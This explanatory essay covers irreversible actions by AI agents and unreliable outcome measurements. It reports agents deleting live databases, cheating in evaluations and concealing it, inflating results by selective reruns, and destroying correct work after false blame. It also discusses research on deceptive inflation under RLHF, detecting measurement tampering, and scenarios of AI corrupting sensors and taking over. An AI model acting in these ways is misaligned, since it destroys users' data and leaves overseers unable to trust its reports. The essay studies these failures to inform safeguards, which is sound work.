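Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, from R0 to R4. They applied them to 536 software tools that AI agents can use through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. The examples below apply the same classes to the city's water:

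| Class | What recovery takes | Example from the city | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Reading a lead sensor | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private draft of the dosing schedule, with the old version saved | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further step with a known, limited cost | Ordering a chemical that the supplier will take back for a fee | 18 |
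| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Dissolving the protective film in old pipes | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Delivering lead to a child's tap | 115 |

Under the suggested policy, an agent may take R0 actions on its own and R1 actions if it reports them afterwards. It needs permission or an agreed budget for R2 actions, and permission each time for R3 actions. It must never take an R4 action on its own authority.

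Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are in the least reversible class. But these labels are drafts that AI systems helped to write and check, and nobody has independently validated them. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed, and reached a rating for 148. Only 75 of those ratings matched the draft, while 67 placed the tool in a less reversible class and 6 in a more reversible one. Some of the disagreement was about definitions, such as whether a notification sent with a change makes the change irreversible. The totals also count the tools available, not how often agents use them, and agents may rarely use the dangerous ones.

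In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit also erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful program compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, so it could remove only the agent's edit. When the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the program left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

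An agent created a database table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action destroyed that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a reviewer who compared the two states would have concluded that the undo had worked.

This conflicts with the third premise, that results must arrive in time. The longer a panel waits for slow results, the more other people build on the plan, and the more of their work a full rollback would destroy. A city that reversed three years of changes to its water system might also remove repairs and new connections unrelated to the chemical.

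Whether an action is reversible can depend on details that aren't clear from its name. When the researchers closed a browser tab containing an unsaved plain-text form and then reopened it, Chromium and Firefox restored the text, but Safari did not. None of the three browsers recovered text from a more elaborate editor.

Asking a person before every action that might be hard to undo can interrupt most ordinary work. Waghmare and Sufi replayed records of an agent's past work through a version of their policy, and only 119 of 770 ordinary, successful runs would have finished without a request for permission. Since people approve most such requests, including dangerous ones, a policy that asks this often may protect less than it appears to.

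### Two deleted databases

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's live database and the backups stored with it. The agent's task concerned a test environment, but it had found an access token with far broader powers than the task required, so damage confinement had failed before the deletion.

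The deletion took a single web request. Abdelwahab reproduces it in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the blog of Railway, the company that hosted the data. Anyone who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent directly by a program took effect immediately.

Railway's first messages suggested that it could not recover the database or the backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full, by 27 April. Railway keeps separate backups at another site in case of disasters. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

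Even with the recovery, the action was not reversible in Waghmare and Sufi's sense, because PocketOS could not restore the data without Railway's help. The recovery also didn't give the rental businesses back the time they had spent without their records. The worrying part for a reviewer is that the database's owner didn't know for days whether the loss was permanent.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). The AI admitted fault, but backups saved only part of the data.

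In both cases the agent confused a test environment with a live one, or acted on one while working on the other. The same mistake could undermine a staged plan, because a trial limits damage only if the planner's actions stay within it.

### Learning when some mistakes are final

The usual guarantees for learning systems assume that no mistake is final. Under that assumption, the learner's average regret per turn will shrink towards zero if it tries its options often enough. This works for a computer that loses $40 by choosing the wrong dose for a day, but not if one of the doses can poison the city, because no number of good days afterwards makes up for that.

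Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use the "Heaven or Hell" problem to illustrate the difficulty of learning from outcomes that cannot be undone. A learner faces two untried actions, one leading to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. If it can learn only by trying them, it can do no better than guess. The dispute over whether people would get only one try at controlling a far more capable AI system raises the same difficulty.

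Curiosity makes irreversible effects harder to avoid. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study learners that are certain to approach the best possible performance in any environment a computer could simulate. Such a learner has to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, unless the environment offers nearly perfect rewards forever, every possible event eventually either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. The learner therefore ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

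The standard definition of success compares the learner with the best that anyone could do from the learner's present position. A learner that has fallen into an inescapable trap therefore still counts as optimal, because nobody could do better from inside the trap.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the usual sum of rewards with a product. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, if none has happened so far. The chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step is then μ₁ × μ₂ × μ₃ × …. A planner that is 99.9 percent safe at each step has a high average, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

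Plaut and colleagues model a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. They define regret as the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. A good learner should bring regret towards zero while asking for help on a shrinking share of steps, but they prove that this is impossible in general. Even if the mentor is perfectly safe, a learner that asks this rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

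The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with one safe action and one slightly risky action, and an answer about one section gives no information about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the learner faces a million situations spread evenly across them and asks for help 100 times. It must guess in nearly every section, so it is wrong about half the time. If each wrong guess carries an average 0.000025 risk of catastrophe, the chance of avoiding catastrophe across half a million wrong guesses is about 4 in a million.

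A guarantee returns under two further conditions. The mentor's way of deciding must be simple enough for an ordinary learner to pick up where mistakes are harmless. Advice about one situation must also be nearly as good in a similar one:

(loss from using advice about x′ in situation x) ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Here L is a constant that measures how quickly advice becomes less reliable as situations change. The learner keeps a score for each rule the mentor might be following, and asks for help at random times to improve those scores. It also asks before taking an action if the current situation is too different from every situation in which the mentor recommended that action. Learning the mentor's rule keeps mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each one. A 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to learners that must earn high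 reward as well as avoid disaster.

These guarantees weaken quickly as the number of features grows. In the 2024 result, with n features and T steps, the limit on regret shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the limit on questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, a million steps with one feature gives limits of 0.01 on regret and 100,000 on questions. With ten features, the limits are 0.52 and about 720,000, so the theory guarantees little safety even if the learner asks for help most of the time. A city's water system has far more than ten relevant features.

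The learner is also only about as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes uses of AI should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. The water panel then faces its original problem again, because engineers who can't predict what a new chemical will do in old pipes can't be safe mentors for using it, although they can recommend the old chemical.

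Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, add deliberate caution. Their agent keeps a list of theories about how the world works, with a probability for each. It considers the most likely theories until they cover a chosen share β of the total probability, then picks the policy with the best worst case among them:

policy = the π that maximizes the smallest value V(π, ν), over the theories ν that the agent is considering

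Suppose the new chemical is worth 0.9 under a theory with probability 0.60, 0.7 under one with probability 0.37, and 0 under a third with probability 0.03. The old chemical is worth 0.6 under all three. With β at 0.95, the agent considers only the first two theories and switches, because the new chemical's worst case is 0.7. With β at 0.99, it must also consider the third, which lowers that worst case to 0, so it keeps the old chemical.

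The agent hands a decision to its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do sufficiently better than the agent's own cautious plan. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and almost stops asking for help. With a high enough β, the agent is also very unlikely to cause an event that has never happened before, provided the event is within a chosen range of complexity. Designers don't have to list the disasters they fear, so this approach would help a panel that had never considered the dangers of lead.

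This protection has two large drawbacks. The calculations are too demanding to carry out in general, so real systems could only approximate the agent. The guarantee also covers unprecedented events whether they are good or bad, so the agent will rarely propose anything new. Cohen and Hutter rely on the mentor to take actions, not merely to veto them, because a person who would never cause a complicated disaster by accident might still fail to recognise the steps towards one when a machine proposes them.

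If no mentor is available, a learner can still decline to act. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a learner that chooses at each step between doing nothing, which is worth 0, and following an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Doing nothing is safe but reveals nothing about what the policy would have achieved, which also limits the value of waiting. They prove that if every situation is very unfamiliar, the learner has no safe way to find out where the policy works.

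When some situations are familiar, the method follows the policy only in situations close to them, and stops where results already show harm. Its long-run guarantee requires results to change gradually from one situation to the next. Old pipes may not meet that condition, because their mineral film can fail suddenly.

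## Outcome measurements that are wrong or manipulated

If the mineral film in the city's old pipes fails, the water panel will find out from a lead reading, a doctor's report or a complaint. The fifth premise of the case for judging by results is that what the reviewer sees is what happened. It can fail in four ways:

| Failure | Example from the city | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | One sample bottle catches a flake of lead solder and the next one doesn't | More samples |
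| Omission | Samplers test taps in homes but not in schools | Sampling in more places |
| Poor proxy | The panel tracks how corrosive the water is at the treatment plant, but lead rises in some old houses anyway | A measurement closer to the harm |
| Interference by the planner | The planner sets the dose, knows the sampling dates and makes the water less corrosive on those days | Readings that the planner can't predict or influence |

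Taking more samples of the same kind helps only with noise. If every reading is off by the same amount b, and readings also vary by chance with standard deviation σ, the average of n readings has an expected squared error of:

b² + σ²/n

Suppose the sampling method lowers every reading by 4 parts per billion, and random error typically shifts a reading by 8. With 60 taps, the panel's average will typically be off by √(16 + 64/60), or 4.13 parts per billion. Sampling 240 taps would cost about four times as much and reduce the error only to 4.03.

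A planner rewarded for low readings can benefit from these flaws without tampering with an instrument. It could favour a treatment that lowers lead in homes but raises it in schools, where nobody takes samples. In the same way, the program that cheated in MONA's box-pushing game put a box in front of the camera without altering the camera itself.

### What a good report is worth

Suppose 70 percent of a planner's plans succeed, and the measurements make 95 percent of the successes look good. They also make 30 percent of the failures look good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a plan with a good report really succeeded is:

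(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.665 / 0.755 ≈ 88%

Now suppose that developers train the planner to get good reports, or that cities keep only the planners that get them. Some of the surviving planners will be ones whose failures look good. If this raises the share of good-looking failures from 30 to 80 percent, the probability becomes:

0.665 / (0.665 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.665 / 0.905 ≈ 73%

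The panel would have guessed a 70 percent chance of success before seeing any report, so it now learns almost nothing from a good one. The share of plans with good reports has risen from 75.5 to 90.5 percent, so the panel will think the planner has improved, although just as many plans fail as before. A bad report is also weaker evidence of failure. The chance that a plan with a bad report succeeded rises from 14 to 37 percent, because most failures no longer get bad reports.

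Selecting planners for good reports can also favour planners that really are better. If the success rate rose to 85 percent while 80 percent of failures looked good, a plan with a good report would have an 87 percent chance of having succeeded, about the same as at the start. The panel can't tell from the reports alone whether its planner is better or only looks better, so it has to examine some of the well-reported plans more closely.

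### Reviewers who see only part of what happened

Training can make a system hide its failures even if nobody tampers with an instrument. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback when raters see only part of what the system did. In their model, a rater estimates how good the events probably were, given the visible part, and rates them accordingly. Training therefore rewards behaviour for how good it looks. For any behaviour:

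(how good it looks) − (how good it is) = E⁺ − E⁻

Here E⁺ is how much the rater overestimates the behaviour on average, and E⁻ is how much the rater underestimates it.

Suppose the best plan for the city is worth 10 but looks worth 8 to the panel, so the left side is 8 − 10 = −2. Another plan is worth 6 but looks worth 9, so the left side is 9 − 6 = +3, and training on the panel's verdicts favours this plan. Whenever training prefers a plan that looks better but is worse, the left side must have gone up, which can happen only if E⁺ has risen or E⁻ has fallen. Lang and colleagues use the term *deceptive inflation* for behaviour that looks better while raising E⁺, and *overjustification* for behaviour that lowers E⁻ but makes the real result worse. Their main theorem is that a system which is best by the raters' standards but not truly best must do at least one of these. It assumes that the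 same events always look the same to the rater and that training has unlimited ratings.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater sees only a log. If an installation fails, the log shows an error message unless the agent has suppressed it. A log with no message could mean that the agent hid a failure or that it never tried. If the rater thinks hiding is unlikely, they prefer a log with no message to one with an error, and the agent learns to hide errors. In another example, successful installations normally leave no message. A rater who suspects that an empty log hides a failure then teaches the agent to print long, unwanted logs. The water panel might similarly get a planner that hides bad news if its members are trusting, or one that spends the city's savings on reassuring reports if they are suspicious.

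Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. Lang and colleagues tested this with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly, in four cases where ordinary training had failed. The correction led to the truly best behaviour in three of them, though the researchers attribute one of the three to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so no number of ratings could show how much the rater would mind the suppression. With real people, developers would also have to estimate what each rater believes about the things they can't see. Small errors in that estimate do little damage if the ratings contain enough information, but otherwise they make the problem worse.

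Lang and colleagues' theorem assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, so it doesn't cover systems that report their own results, such as an AI asset manager telling its client that the investments are growing. Showing raters the results, as RLHS does, is not enough if those results are incomplete or come from the planner.

### Detecting tampered readings

A planner that changes its readings may carry some internal trace of having done so. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents researchers with the problem of finding such traces. They start with a language model that has learned to predict several measurements of an outcome, including tampered readings. People understand a set of easy cases well enough to rule out tampering, but in a wider set some apparent successes are fake and nobody can label which.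 The task is to turn the model into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones.

Researchers at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research hope that a model can predict a tampered reading only if it has detected what makes the reading wrong. They built four sets of examples. In the simplest, a short program describes a robber and a protector acting on a vault that contains a diamond. Three readings cover the shine, hardness and name of the vault's contents. In a fake success, all three readings indicate a diamond, but the diamond is gone. Another set consists of stories by GPT-4 about an AI system that must reach a profit target. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and reviews the transactions, and in some stories the AI plans to fool the auditor.

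One technique uses cases where the readings disagree. If the hardness reading indicates a diamond but the shine reading doesn't, somebody may have tampered with one and failed with the other. The technique trains a detector to recognize the model's internal state in such cases, then uses it to look for the same signs when all the readings agree. This technique worked best on the profit stories, but it was still far from perfect. It also depends on tampering that sometimes changes only some of the readings, and a planner skilled enough to change them all at once would leave few such cases to learn from.

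Results on the other sets were mixed. Four techniques beat simple methods on the diamond task. According to the paper's discussion, none of the four came close to a detector trained on the true answers, but its summary table lists all four as doing so. On a set about whether computer programs were correct, no technique made much progress, and the simple methods did better than the specialised ones. Roger and colleagues used small models and built the discrepancies themselves, and they call the diamond set their least realistic. The benchmark established a way to measure detection, but its 2023 results are a starting point and don't show how well anyone could detect tampering by a current planner.

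### How often agents cheat

AI agents sometimes cheat on ordinary tasks, which can make their success misleading. The AI security company Gray Swan measures how often this happens in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a record of safety tests launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and averages each model's score over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, at the other extreme. Rates vary so much among Google's models that a reviewer can't infer a planner's honesty from who made it.

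Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than tampering with a score. In one case Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. A measurement of the free space would have been correct but would not have shown the harm to the other team.

Even the lowest rate is hard to interpret. An average of 0.8 percent could come from an agent that cheats in 20 percent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. A city whose task resembled that scenario would have reason to worry. The rates also count only cheating that Gray Swan recognised, so a model could get a low score by cheating rarely or by cheating in ways the test doesn't catch.

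Cheating also undermines tests of what models can do. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A model that completes a difficult task may have exploited a flaw in the task instead of using the skill the evaluators wanted to measure.

Asking the planner whether it cheated is a weak safeguard. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the models in AISI's study failed to acknowledge their cheating, and that fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them. More capable models weren't more likely to cheat, so the researchers suspect training methods are the cause. This is mildly encouraging, since developers can change those methods. But a more capable model that cheats equally often can do more damage each time, and its cheating may be harder to spot.

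Some agents also take steps to avoid detection. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation organisation METR, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and tried to conceal something. A list of known incidents can't show how common this behaviour is, and it leaves out any agent that concealed its actions successfully.

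### Reports that leave out the failures

A report can mislead even if every number in it is a real measurement. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new method for training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The researchers compared the models' results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

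On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. That fell to 15 percent after the researchers corrected for its slower training and left out what the task didn't allow. Claude Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance, but it reported an improvement in its write-up. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments and kept the better scores. Their records show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

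Rerunning a method and reporting only the best score turns noise into bias. If chance typically moves a score by 2 points, the best of ten runs will, on average, make a useless method look about 3 points better than it is. The score is genuine, but the reader needs to know about the other nine runs. Claude Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods did little or came from earlier work.

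When Epoch AI later tested GPT-6 Astra, the model got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorised from its training data. It didn't mention this. The researchers worked it out partly because the model had searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation, a clue that a reviewer with only the write-up and the score would not have had.

These researchers could see the working records and had experience in the field. The water panel could get some of the same protection by requiring the planner to log every trial, including abandoned ones, and by repeating the best trial with fresh samples. If luck produced the original result, the repeat will usually be worse. A repeat wouldn't reveal that the planner had copied its method, though the panel might not care about that as long as the water was safe.

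### False reports of failure

Measurements can also make a success look like a failure. In the Bayes calculation, 5 percent of successful plans get a bad report. If the panel stopped a good plan because of a false alarm about the city's water, some savings would be lost. The false alarm could do more harm if the planner tried to fix a problem that didn't exist.

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tested how AI agents respond to false blame. In each of 365 tasks, the agent either inherited correct work or did the work itself. It was then told, in a message, a file or a project note, that this work had caused a later problem. The agent could find evidence in favour of the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were on a system it couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for those facts.

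Of 14 models run in the programming agent Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged its correct work least often, in 12.5 percent of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60.06 percent. In one task, an infrastructure manager wrongly blamed a website's approved security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the existing one would disable encrypted connections, but removed it anyway.

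Weaker models mostly accepted the blame in the false report and then made the destructive change. Stronger models did damage less often, and when they did, they had often already found evidence that the work was sound. Agents were somewhat worse at using the evidence when they had just completed and checked the work themselves.

Two simple restrictions made agents less likely to damage correct work after a false accusation. Across two models and four agent programs, agents without any safeguard did such damage in 41.9 percent of runs. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work reduced this to 13.2 percent. Blocking irreversible actions when an agent showed signs of accepting blame without evidence reduced it to 10.8 percent. Because the test included only false accusations, an agent that ignored all complaints would have got a perfect score. Mao and colleagues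 note that others could extend the test to justified complaints, which would show whether the safeguards also make agents ignore real faults.

The panel doesn't have to decide at once whether an alarm is true. Suppose a laboratory contaminates a batch of bottles and reports high lead. The city could hand out filters and test again the same week, which would protect residents if the reading was right and do little harm if it was wrong. If the planner immediately changed the water's chemistry instead, the change could dissolve the film in pipes that had been safe.

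### Christiano's story

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines how a society might come to depend on measurements it can no longer check. He didn't offer it as his main prediction. He assumes that AI is harder to align, that society handles it more competently, and that things turn out worse than he actually expects.

In the story, AI systems run factories, manage investments and plan wars, until people can no longer tell a good factory design from a bad one. People instead judge by results, such as products selling, money appearing in their accounts, and cities staying safe in elaborate war games. This step is plausible because the water panel responded the same way. Some of these results are good evidence, since a customer knows whether a product works and an investor can withdraw money. But nobody can check the outcome of a war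 that hasn't happened.

The story then turns to fraud. A financial adviser puts clients' money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report sales that never took place. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can make the messages from it look reassuring. The write-ups that Epoch AI studied are a much milder version of this, and agents in AISI's evaluations passed in ways the testers hadn't intended. This part of the story requires only AI systems that earn reward for good reports, not ones that plan to take over.

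When someone discovers a fraud, developers sensibly correct the old figures and apply a large penalty in training. They also add satellites, cameras and other indicators, and audit the auditors. The AI systems learn that their goal includes making sure that nothing looks suspicious the following year.

This could teach honesty, if honest work is the most reliable way to look good a year later, or it could teach better concealment, as ordinary training did in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. A small experiment can't show which of these a very capable system would learn from millions of audits. An honest system and one that had learned to conceal would produce the same training data until the second found a fraud that no audit would ever uncover.

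The decisive change comes when machines also design, build and maintain the sensors. People can take a factory apart, but they can't tell whether its parts are for consumer goods or weapons. They train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger, but the watchdogs can always produce a frightening story. Sceptical AI auditors always find a problem they can't demonstrate in a way people would understand, while others always say there is no problem, and people eventually stop listening.

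A society could refuse to take this step by keeping some simple instruments that people build and read, and by forbidding any factory whose purpose no one can explain. In Christiano's story, countries take the step because they fear falling behind their rivals and because life is going well by every measure they have. Both pressures are realistic, but neither makes the step inevitable. He adds that the story, which takes place over about three years, would be much less frightening if change were slower, since people would have more time to solve the problems.

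In the end, AI systems disable or corrupt the sensors everywhere, and no report shows any trouble. This is the least supported part of the story, because many separate systems would have to act in compatible ways, and an inspection system rewarded for exposing fraud would seem to have a strong incentive to report the tampering. In the story, its warning would not help because people can no longer tell it from the thousands of false ones. That is plausible if no one can check any of the warnings, but much less plausible if people can still verify even a few. Christiano's experts similarly conclude, too late, that only people who could recognise real dangers and think of new things to measure could have improved the sensors, and that this work was too slow.

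### Independent readings, audits and random inspections

The city could put some measurements outside the planner's control by having an independent laboratory choose the taps and dates without telling the planner in advance. This prevents the planner from preparing for a sample or changing the result, but the sample can still be incomplete. The theorem of Lang and colleagues applies even when the system can't tamper with the instruments, because training still favours whatever gets the best readings.

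Several independent measurements are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose that each of three measurements makes 30 percent of failures and 95 percent of successes look good, as before, and that their errors are unrelated. A failed plan would then look good on all three only 2.7 percent of the time, and a plan that looked good on all three would have an almost 99 percent chance of having succeeded. If all three were wrong in the same cases because of a shared cause, that chance would be 88 percent, the same as with one measurement. The number of measurements therefore matters less than whether a single cause could make them all wrong.

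A later audit can catch what the first readings missed, and a penalty can discourage cheating. Suppose cheating gains g if nobody finds out and costs L if somebody does, and the chance of discovery is p. Cheating then pays, on average, if:

(1 − p) × g > p × L

With a gain of 1 and a 20 percent chance of discovery, a penalty above 4 makes cheating unprofitable. With a 1 percent chance, the penalty must exceed 99, and if an audit can never discover the cheating, no penalty works. In training, large penalties also increase the reward for finding ways to cheat that are unlikely to be discovered. If an audit is slow, evidence can also disappear, as lead did from the blood of Washington's residents, and the city may have replaced the planner by the time anyone knows what it did.

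The panel could check how reliable its ordinary reports are by having inspectors pick some well-reported plans at random and find out what really happened, however much work that takes. If 30 percent of failures look good, about 12 of every 100 well-reported plans will turn out to have failed. If selection has raised that share to 80 percent, about 27 will. A hundred inspections are usually enough to distinguish these two cases, and the panel can then correct the probability it uses for all the other plans. The planner must not be able to predict which plans the inspectors will choose. Lang and colleagues suggest something similar for training, a mixture of many partial observations that are easy to collect and a few complete ones that take more effort.

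Random inspection works less well for rare harm or for a single large plan. A city with one new water treatment has no other treatments to sample, but its inspectors can choose homes at random, cut out pieces of pipe and test water that has stood overnight. If the treatment has badly affected 10 of 1,000 homes, inspecting 50 at random has about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of them. They would do better to check more homes with old lead pipes, while keeping some random inspections for dangers they haven't thought of.

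These protections fail together when they share a weak point. The independent laboratory, the yearly auditors and the inspectors may all enter their results in a database that the planner maintains, or use copies of the same AI model to interpret the evidence. They may all test only for lead while the new treatment releases something else. Even with complete access, the inspectors may not know what a failure would look like, as in Christiano's factories.

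The panel can partly address the problems with the database and the shared model by using evidence from a hospital that tests children's blood and keeps its own records, since that evidence wouldn't pass through the planner or the utility. But doctors can interpret those tests only because people already know what lead does to children. If no one understood a substance's effects, doctors could have perfect records and still not know which results to worry about.

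## Whether trial and error works when the planner is far more capable

A result can also be easy to understand but not reveal the most important effect. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), AI alignment researcher John Wentworth imagines asking a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The generator works as promised, so he publishes the plans. He never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. Asking would have revealed the danger, but his original request didn't call for that information. Eventually people work out how to do it, and anyone can build a nuclear weapon at home.

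The measurements in this story are correct and arrive immediately, but they show too little about the plan, and nobody can take the plans back once they are online. The second and fourth premises of the case for judging by results therefore both fail. This is more likely when the planner is far more capable than its reviewers, because it can propose things nobody has experience with.

Wentworth writes about *iterative design*, in which engineers try something, see what goes wrong and try again. If this process is enough to make powerful AI safe, he reasons, people will probably survive, because they will fix the problems they see. The worst dangers lie where it breaks down, so he wants researchers to concentrate on those cases. His reasoning supports that priority, but it doesn't show that the process will break down.

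### How the cycle can break down

Two reasons trial and error might fail were already familiar in 2022. An AI system's abilities might jump suddenly, or it might behave well only to deceive the people watching it. Wentworth adds several reasons that require neither a sudden jump nor deception.

Incentives may hide problems. Suppose a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop their programs from reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while customers' experience gets worse. Wentworth thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback similarly fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see, even in weak systems, because training favours mistakes that people tend to overlook. The shopping chatbots that misled their customers are a good example, though showing raters how the purchases turned out reduced the damage.

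Humanity has survived even though organisations have always given people reasons to hide problems. Wentworth argues that this is because it was hard for any mistake to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology.

People may also not know what to look for. Wentworth describes a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder, which looks to him like a strange ritual with a dung heap. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another claims that the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough chemistry to tell who is right, however long they argue. He could find out by throwing a pinch of the powder on a fire, but he would have to know that a pinch was safe. Hiring an expert doesn't solve this, because it takes some expertise to recognise a good expert.

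Feedback can also come too slowly, as with leaded petrol. Finally, trial and error can improve only what people can measure. In an example Wentworth borrows from Paul Christiano, a campaigner can learn by experimenting how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the vote soon shows what worked. But nobody can learn that way how to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the society he wants. The city's water panel at least knows that it wants cheap water without lead. Wentworth thinks that working out what people want is a central problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

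Some readers of the essay objected that iterative design works to varying degrees, because fields differ in how good their feedback is, how soon it arrives and how often people can try again. Researchers can also restate a problem in a form they can test ideas on, as Redwood Research did when it built examples of tampered measurements. A reply under the essay agreed that making hidden problems visible is one of the main approaches, and gave this as a reason to value *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI models. So researchers may be able to make iterative design work in some of the cases that worry Wentworth.

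### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that would kill everyone if its aims were wrong. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas work. He accepts that weaker systems can provide many kinds of information beforehand, but nobody would survive a sufficiently bad failure to learn from it. Learning theory has the same difficulty with errors a learner can't recover from.

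Yudkowsky returned to this in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI means artificial superintelligence. He uses space probes as examples because engineers can't reach them to make repairs. The designers of the Viking 1 lander had planned for this by making it able to receive new software from Earth. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could never receive another correction.

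The Mars Observer probe went silent in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Its engineers knew the relevant physics, had learned from earlier probes and had tested the equipment on Earth. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked into the feed lines during eleven months in space and exploded when the engine restarted. The ground tests had not reproduced those months in space.

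These cases show that careful preparation can fall short, but Yudkowsky chose them because they failed. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) points to the Moon landing as a complicated project that worked the first time, because engineers had learned enough from safer tests. Carlsmith also counts a sip from a new bottle of water as a critical try, since the water could contain a deadly poison, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. Having only one try is alarming when failure is also reasonably likely.

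Carlsmith ties the critical try to the point at which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. He distinguishes four ways of reaching it:

- One AI agent could take over alone.
- Several agents could take over together, and are able to coordinate.
- People would lose control if several agents sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- People would lose control if several agents did so over a long period.

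He thinks people may be able to prevent the first by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system. The second is harder to prevent, because people will probably need some AI agents to contain others. The third is harder still, because it can happen even if the agents can't communicate. The fourth is easier to prevent than the third because people have time to correct one agent before the next causes trouble.

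There may also be more than one critical try, since surviving one very powerful system doesn't make the next one safe. The chances of surviving each try multiply, as they did for the learner that had to avoid catastrophe at every step. If each try carries a 5 percent risk, the chance of surviving 20 is about 36 percent. If the risk starts at 5 percent and halves each time, the chance stays at about 90 percent however many tries follow. A reader of *Irretrievability* pointed out that if the tries never end, disaster eventually becomes certain unless the risk at the nth try falls faster than 1/n. So one success is enough only if people learn enough from it to make the next try much safer.

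### Learning something and learning enough

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano accepts that there will be a critical first try, but objects that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that people can learn nothing about alignment before it. Researchers can already build small models of alignment failures, and their understanding of AI systems still falls short of standards they already have, so they can tell whether they are making progress. Christiano also expects developers to keep training systems as those systems gradually become more capable, so safety methods won't have to keep working across one drastic jump from weak to strong systems.

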